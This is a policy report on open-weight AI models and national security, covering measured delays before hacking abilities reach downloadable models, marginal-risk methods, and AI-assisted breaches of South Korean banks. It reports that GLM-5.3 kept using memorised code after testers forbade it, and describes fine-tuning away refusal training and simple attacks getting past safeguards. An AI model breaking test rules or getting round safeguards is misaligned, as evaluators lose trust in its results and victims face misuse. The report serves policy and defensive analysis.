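# Defence priorities in the open-source AI debate and how they bear on national security

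## Open-weight models and the two meanings of defence priorities

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. A hospital and a criminal gang can get the same file, and nobody can take it back. Since about 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. "Defence priorities" in this debate can mean the protective measures a society needs once capable models circulate freely, or what armed forces want from the companies that build AI. The two meanings are easy to confuse and can lead to opposite advice.

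### Weights and ways of getting at them

Training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, means feeding it enormous amounts of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts text well. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares these billions or trillions of numbers to dials. After training, the numbers hold much of what the model has learned. They and some code are enough to run the model, so the developer can release it without the training text.

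Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Once a model's weights are released, copying them takes only a download, but running the model can still be demanding. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of a good laptop. A company or a state can rent machines that can run such a model, but a lone amateur will more likely use a small open-weight model that fits on a home computer.

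Developers offer access in several grades. The named models in the table are examples that Bengio and colleagues give.

| Kind of access | An everyday case | Named model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, through an app | An illustrator types a description into a website and gets a picture back | Midjourney v7 |
| Closed, through an API (a channel by which other software sends requests) | A bank's website passes customers' questions to the developer's servers and displays the replies | Claude 4 |
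| Closed, with fine-tuning on the developer's servers | An insurer uploads old letters so that the model picks up the house style | GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | A clinic downloads a model and summarises patients' notes on a computer in its back office | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training code and data all public | A university group retrains the model from scratch to trace where an error came from | BLOOM, whose licence still restricts some uses |

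A closed model's weights stay on machines that the developer controls, however much access the developer offers to the model. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although officials and journalists often use it for both. In software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the whole program under a permissive licence. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and often the training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or fully check how it came to behave as it does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights still matter most for governance, because a person needs nothing else to repurpose a model. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats a model as open if its weights are public.

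Repurposing usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples. The clinic in the table might fine-tune its model on a few thousand well-written summaries. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, which makes it useful to attackers as well as clinics. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again using examples in which the model complies. Users can also weaken this safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did so while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

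Distillation can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This works on closed models too, until the owner notices and shuts the accounts. Keeping weights private therefore slows the spread of an ability but does not prevent it.

### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model controls every user's access to it. It can read requests, block some of them, ban an account, fix a weakness for everyone overnight, or retire the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls over the published version. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can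 release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and firms that have built products on the old version inherit its flaws. Attackers can also study an open-weight model at leisure for weaknesses that similar closed models may share.

Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". After release, a licence is the only control left, and it restrains only people who fear a lawsuit.

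Users gain a good deal in exchange:

- **Privacy.** Sensitive records need never travel to another company's servers.
- **Local control.** The model keeps working, unchanged, whatever its developer later decides.
- **Customisation.** Users have adapted open-weight models for legal drafting, medical notes and minority languages that large companies neglect.
- **Independence from the supplier.** If one cloud company raises its prices, the same file runs at another, which limits the power of a few large firms over everyone else.
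- **Cost.** A speaker in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* estimates that Chinese open models offer "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the price. That is a rough figure with no benchmark attached, though it helps explain why American developers use them.
- **Research and scrutiny.** Academics and small firms can examine and improve systems they could never afford to train.

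Some of these benefits are less general than they sound. CSET points out that many users lack the data and computing power to fine-tune a model or experiment with it at scale. The argument from scrutiny relies on the record of open-source software, whose best-known success is the Linux operating system. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recounts that Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991 and that it now underpins cloud computing, supercomputers and drones. The comparison holds for ordinary defects, because when volunteers find a hole in Linux, its users want the repair and install it. It fails for misuse, because the attacker would have to install the repair and prefers the model as it was.

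### Protecting a society and equipping an army

If nobody can recall a model, a society has to be able to withstand its misuse. This is the first meaning of defence priorities, which Bengio and colleagues call societal resilience. Some measures make an attack harder to carry out. Companies that manufacture DNA to order can screen those orders for dangerous sequences, and employers can require a second proof of identity at login. Other measures limit the damage or speed the recovery, such as dividing a network into sealed compartments, keeping backups offline and stockpiling vaccines. These defences work whether the attacker's model was open, stolen or home-made, but hardly anyone has measured how well they perform against attackers who use AI.

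In the second sense, defence priorities are those of defence ministries, which want capable models that run on their own classified networks, that their staff can adapt, and that no supplier can withdraw or restrict during an operation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used the phrase this way in a 2024 brief. The need became concrete in February 2026, when the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Claude was already in use on classified networks, and Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, found that in October it was still unclear whether the military had an adequate replacement.

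The Pentagon, the US defence department, which also calls itself the War Department, responded by spreading its business across more suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with companies, eight by the end of the day, to put their AI on its classified networks. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and called open source "a new effort" for the department, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia covers its open Nemotron models, according to To Vima's *Top AI companies agree to Pentagon deals for classified work*.

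Meta's Llama models show how the two senses of defence priorities can conflict. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the People's Liberation Army, described a tool with potential military uses that they had built on Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use but did not stop them. Dawn published the Reuters report that November as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use Llama, a step that RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, discusses alongside the Chinese case. An official responsible for protecting the public from misuse would want Meta to withhold its next set of weights, while a procurement officer would want Meta to publish them because no supplier can switch off a downloaded model.

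An academic paper about a tool is weak evidence that any army fielded it, so the harm in this case may have been small. The conflict is also only partial. A company could give its weights to a ministry under contract without publishing them, which would give the armed forces local control without giving anyone else the model. But the armed forces would lose the outside testing that a public model receives and the many independent firms able to adapt it, and they would again have to negotiate terms with a single supplier.

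### From imagined misuse to the market of late 2026

In 2023 and 2024 both camps argued mostly about the future. While the Biden administration was gathering opinions on open weights, CSET quoted Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of openness, who rated the dangers of closed systems well above "any imagined catastrophe" from open ones. On the other side, the Centre for the Governance of AI worried about highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future". The models people could download at the time were clearly weaker than the best closed ones, and most were Western. CSET saw a possible American advantage in having much of the open ecosystem in the United States and allied countries, and it mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek only as one of several foreign developers whose importance was hard to judge.

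That advantage did not last. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford finding that by September, Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had replaced Llama as the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face. Six months later, outside developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. American companies also kept publishing open-weight models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first since 2019.

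The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that it trails the best public closed models by about three months, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails them by about six. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service in October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarked that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so high relative to the most capable models of the day.

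Misuse has become a practical problem over the same period. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. A company can monitor only the services it runs, not private copies of its models. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The supply of open-weight models may not last. China's president, Xi Jinping, praised open source in July 2026 and in the same speech called for monitoring and emergency-response systems. Earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between Chinese authorities and companies including Alibaba about limiting foreign access. Such limits would affect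 future models, since other people already have copies of the published ones.

### The order of the decisions

A government that has to act in this market first needs to know how much time it has. The preparation window runs from a capability's first appearance in a closed model to its appearance in one that anybody can download, and its length determines which protective measures can be finished. The government also needs to know who would gain from a release. A release matters for security to the extent of its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, and that may differ greatly between a novice and a state intelligence service. Once developers and testers have a likely attacker in mind, they can work out what to check and which safeguards to build in before the weights are released. Some dangerous capability will get through regardless,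 so the government must then get software and networks repaired within the window and control the physical steps, such as ordering DNA, needed to turn a plan for a biological weapon into a weapon.

The defence ministry meanwhile has to choose the tasks for which its forces should run open-weight models, and the country as a whole has to settle how far it can depend on models from a rival state. Those answers inform the government's decision to allow, delay or restrict a release, and a formal model can help compare these options. The government must then write its decision into laws and policies that still work once the weights are public. Finally, it has to decide which defences to fund first, when the evidence for some of them is thin.

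## Estimating how soon a capability becomes freely downloadable

To measure how long a preparation window lasted, an evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between the two releases. OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the method, calculates a gap of 4.3 months for a score that o1-preview reached first and R1 reached later.

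If C(s) is the date on which a closed model first reached score s, and O(s) is the date on which an open-weight model first did, the gap is O(s) − C(s). This is simple to calculate but hard to use, because officials need forecasts and published estimates measure past gaps. The 4.3-month gap was known by January 2025, but an official who wanted it as a forecast in September 2024 could not have calculated it, because O(s) was still in the future. A past gap is a good forecast only if open-weight developers keep catching up at the same pace.

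The essay also points out a bias that makes the gap between closed and open models look longer than it is. The first model past a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so a lucky run is more likely to bring forward the date when a closed model first passes.

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first measurement of the gap in these abilities between open-weight and frontier models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June.

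AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The full set has 96 tasks, but only these 70 allow comparison with older models. AISI rates 18 of the 70 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

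The second test used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier.

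AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Measured at the midpoints, the gap shrank by about a third in a year, though the newer figure depends on two models. AISI gives the cyber range less weight than the short tasks because it has few ranges, and because a model may stall either because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

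The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could buy about 70 full runs of V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra runs help when one success in many attempts is enough, but not when the model fails at the same step every time.

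### American tests and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, tested GLM-5.2 separately and found the same four-month gap for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks in a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty to place each AI model on one scale. On that scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of six months.

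Nearly all the later tests use ExploitBench, one of CAISI's benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit, code that turns the flaw into access or control. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, for results ranging from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used ExploitBench. The British and American institutes published it on 23 July, days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

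The security firm Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3 on longer attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model had solved any scenario in the firm's CyScenarioBench by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to follow, which suggests that open-weight models trail closed ones by around half a year. GLM-5.2 had often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but got no further. Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder suite that requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying coherent over a long operation.

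### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Selected defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights therefore became public around 28 August, 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic's announcement. The preparation window is the full 143 days because Z.ai could still turn users away until the weights were public.

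The 143-day figure is meaningful only if GLM-5.3 can do what Mythos Preview could. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmark on GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. With one attempt per flaw, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, or 52.1%, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The Japanese figure for GLM-5.2 was 21.0%, almost the same as CAISI's, so the two sets of results look comparable. GLM-5.3's average score was therefore higher than that of GPT-5.5, also an April model, and about five percentage points below Mythos Preview's.

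The difference was larger at the top of the scale, where a model can run code of its choice. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this with 21 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 did it with seven in the Japanese institute's test. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Anthropic pooled two versions of the benchmark and the Japanese institute allowed one attempt, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. Defenders had a little under five months before better exploits in general became freely downloadable, and may have had longer before the same was true of complete takeover of a program.

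Timing also depends on the stage of the attack. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws. Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Within three months of Mythos 5's release, anyone could download a model that was as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

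### Where the evaluators of GLM-5.3 agree

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The same article reports that in Anthropic's tests, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

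Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its case for restricting Mythos looks stronger if a rival's open release looks reckless. Its comparison of safeguards warrants the most skepticism, since Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defences far better than an outsider does. Its finding about capability is easier to accept because parties with other interests got similar results. On ExploitBench, the Japanese institute got 52%, Z.ai 54% and CAISI about 61%. Part of the spread comes from the scoring rules. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw, while Z.ai pooled whatever the model achieved over three attempts, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to report a high score, but neither government institute sells a model.

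Irregular also ranked GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model it had tested. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of 13 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once and refused none of them. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

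Evaluators differ on the length of the gap. The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. CAISI's estimate of four months would put it level with the closed models of April, and Epoch's with those of January or February. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of tests. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks in controlled environments, so a benchmark close to that training should overstate its ability more than a broad index does. A government worried mainly about exploits for known flaws should plan on the shorter figure. The longer one is more relevant to whole attacks on networks, where Irregular's results also show closed models well ahead.

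### Errors that shorten or lengthen the estimate

Some faults in the tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. One is contamination, where a model's training data included the answers. The firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used code it had memorized from the original program. In a separate test, Irregular forbade this, but the model repeatedly did it anyway. Cutting off internet access does not prevent it, because the memorized code is stored in the model's weights.

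CAISI's results suggest how much contamination might matter. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about six points. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a gap of about 36 points. Contamination may not explain all of this difference, because the tasks differ and the public test is nearly saturated. Closed models also memorise code, so contamination distorts the estimate only to the extent that it helps open or closed models more. It may also affect ExploitBench scores, because the software flaws the test uses are public and the training data may have included write-ups of some of them.

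Cyber ranges are easier than real networks. AISI's ranges have no human defenders trying to remove the attacker and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. This inflates the scores of both open and closed models. It probably also hides part of the difference between them, because the lapses Irregular saw in open-weight models during long operations would do more damage to an attack on a defended network. According to Digital Today, when Mythos Preview first completed the 32-step attack, AISI's researchers concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access.

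Weak elicitation, a failure to bring out what a model can do, has the opposite effect. The Japanese institute nearly published a badly wrong result because of it. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that scores an exploit. The institute then changed three settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it during a task, and the average rose to 8.34. On 2 October the institute had concluded from GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited degree. The GLM-5.3 result made that conclusion out of date four weeks later.

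The amount of computing that testers allow has a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, which measures a model's ability by how many hours the tasks it can handle would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex handled tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A higher token limit does not always change the gap between open-weight and closed models, since closed models gain from it too. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

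Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* independently tested how well models break into websites and other systems. V4 Pro alone did not improve much on earlier open-weight models, but it did when combined with GLM 5.1, an older Z.ai model. An evaluator who tests models one at a time will miss this and report too long a window.

Even a well-measured gap can give a poor forecast when the frontier jumps. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of the 32 steps on AISI's range. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in three runs out of ten. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a later version completed it in six out of ten, and AISI no longer had tests hard enough to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts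 that some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Whether Anthropic exaggerated hardly matters for the preparation window, because two companies had reached the new level in the same month.

AISI warned in July that its 4-to-7-month estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. GLM-5.3 repeated most of it on ExploitBench by the end of August. On the Japanese scores, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's result only ten weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. Open-weight models can therefore also improve suddenly, and a government that waits for gradual progress may get no warning.

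### The hardware an attacker needs

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the precision CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, they take up 320 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so three of them can store the model with some memory left to run it. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would almost fill ten H200s, and a practical installation needs many more.

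These needs may not delay an attack by much, because attackers can rent the same chips by the hour. Commercial hosts also run popular open-weight models for paying customers, though a host can monitor those customers. 日本時事新聞 mentions a reported case in which attackers avoided the cost by installing an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked. Even at commercial prices, the expense is small. The Japanese institute put the cost of the whole GLM-5.3 test at about $679 for 41 exploit attempts, or $16.57 each, and the running time at 74 hours. The larger obstacle for an inexperienced attacker is probably setting up such a system and keeping it working.

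### One window for each capability

The gap between open and closed models in general ability is a poor guide to the gap in hacking. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026, slightly more than the three months they had measured the previous October. Over roughly the same period, AISI saw the gap in hacking shrink.

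| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, broad index | 6 to 7 |
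| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models generally | Hacking, 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best at each date since January 2026 | General | 4 |

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability according to CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, but further behind in hacking according to Epoch AI's. The two groups used different benchmarks and did not always test the same models, so nobody can yet say with confidence which gap is wider. The best open-weight model overall also need not be the best at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example, because Moonshot cut its hacking data, but its weights were released only after CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute had published their results on GLM-5.3.

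These tests don't show how soon biological capabilities will become freely downloadable. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results, so a health ministry would have no evidence for applying the figure of four to seven months to biology.

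For hacking, a planner can apply the range to the newest closed capability. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, one that writes exploits as well as Mythos 5 should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. October is the safer deadline for urgent repairs, because a defender who finishes too soon loses little. Even October may be too late against a state that can steal or distil a closed model, because it does not have to wait for an open release.

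## Working out which attackers an open release helps

Hacking skills have been reaching open-weight models four to seven months after they appear in closed ones, but a government cannot tell from that lag whose attacks to expect. An agency that already employs exploit writers gains little from a model that writes exploits, while someone who could never hire an exploit writer may gain a lot. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling such cases apart by estimating marginal risk, which is the risk open models add compared with closed ones and with older technologies such as web search.

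### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps. A digital bank robbery can serve as an example.

1. Specify the threat. "Hackers will use AI" is too vague to assess. "A thief enters a bank's network through an unpatched web server and sells the customer records" is specific enough.
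2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Thieves already buy stolen passwords and use free scanning tools.
3. List the existing defences, again without open models, such as software updates, network monitoring and the police.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition. Installing an update is cheap, but replacing a system that its manufacturer no longer supports is not.
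6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that a critic can see which one to dispute.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed work on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Researchers disagreed partly because they had covered different steps and made different assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated detection of software flaws. But their survey came out in February 2024, two and a half years before anyone could download a model as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.3, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences did. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models to assess its marginal risk.

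Specifying a threat includes specifying the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang wants developers to write this description before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer can test whether a model helps an expert, find that it doesn't, and wrongly conclude that it helps nobody.

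A state hacking unit has a lot of all six and can spend years on one target. Organised criminals have money, infrastructure and some skilled members, but they need a return within months. Low-skill opportunists have little except time, and there may be very many of them.

The expected yearly harm from one class of attacker is roughly N × p × L, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and L is the average damage when it does. The marginal risk is how much the release changes this product. Suppose opportunists make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed once, while a state unit makes 20 and succeeds ten times. A release that raises the opportunists' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% adds four break-ins a year. If the same release raises the state unit's rate from 50% to 55%, it adds one. The state unit is still far more dangerous per attempt, but it accounts for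 more of the added harm only if each of its break-ins does more than four times as much damage as one by opportunists.

### Small additions and a fixed baseline

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raised the "boiling frog" scenario as an objection to judging releases by marginal risk alone. Each new model may add only a little to the risk from existing technology, so each looks acceptable, but the additions accumulate. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, twelve releases raise it by about 80%.

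Let R₀ be the risk on a chosen date and Rₙ the risk after n releases. The usual test measures Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, the risk added by the latest release. A fixed baseline also limits Rₙ − R₀, the total increase since the chosen date. For example, a government might choose January 2026, estimate how many serious breaches its banks could expect at that time, and decide in advance how large an increase it would tolerate.

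Developers do not share such a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that some organisations compare a model with an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or with competitors' models. A developer that can choose its baseline can usually find one that makes its release look harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing an open-weight release only with earlier open-weight releases, because nobody can withdraw any of them if their total risk turns out to be too high.

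A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because once other developers have pushed the risk past the limit, the next release fails even if withholding it would prevent nothing. A government therefore needs both comparisons. It can use the risk added by the latest release to judge whether stopping that release would help, and the total rise in risk, whoever caused it, to judge how much more defence the country needs.

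Comparing an open release with closed models can also mislead, because two models with equal scores pose different risks if the provider of one can refuse customers. When GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploit-writing, anyone could download GLM-5.3, but only selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would use this kind of comparison to set the level of scrutiny, giving the most to releases that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests to those that match it and lighter tests to those well below it.

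### The South Korean breaches

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several South Korean financial institutions. By 14 October, the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Four of the firms were banks: Shinhan, KB Kookmin, BNK Busan and Hana. The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but the regulator found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

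Investigators also found traces of ARTEX, an open-source AI agent for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Some of the attacking web servers contained a Chinese phrase naming ARTEX's control panel, as 정 (2026) reports in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*. ARTEX connects to a separate language model, such as DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Claude, according to a Reuters report that Claims Journal published as *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

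Most of what is known about the models and the attacker comes from the American security firm CrowdStrike, which analysed servers and coding sessions that it linked to the attacks. It concluded that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé, giving an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, but these details may be false. Claims Journal reports that a man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

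No authority has confirmed who carried out the breaches. On 14 October the regulator was still investigating whether one group was behind them all. On 23 October the police were still pursuing a suspect after another investigative agency had declined to open a case, according to 서울신문's *금융권 해킹, 경찰이 계속 수사…“피의자 끝까지 추적”* (2026).

The role of closed models is also unclear. CrowdStrike reported that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. The sessions took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which the attacker also used to run GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. In some of these accounts, "Claude" could therefore mean the tool running another company's model.

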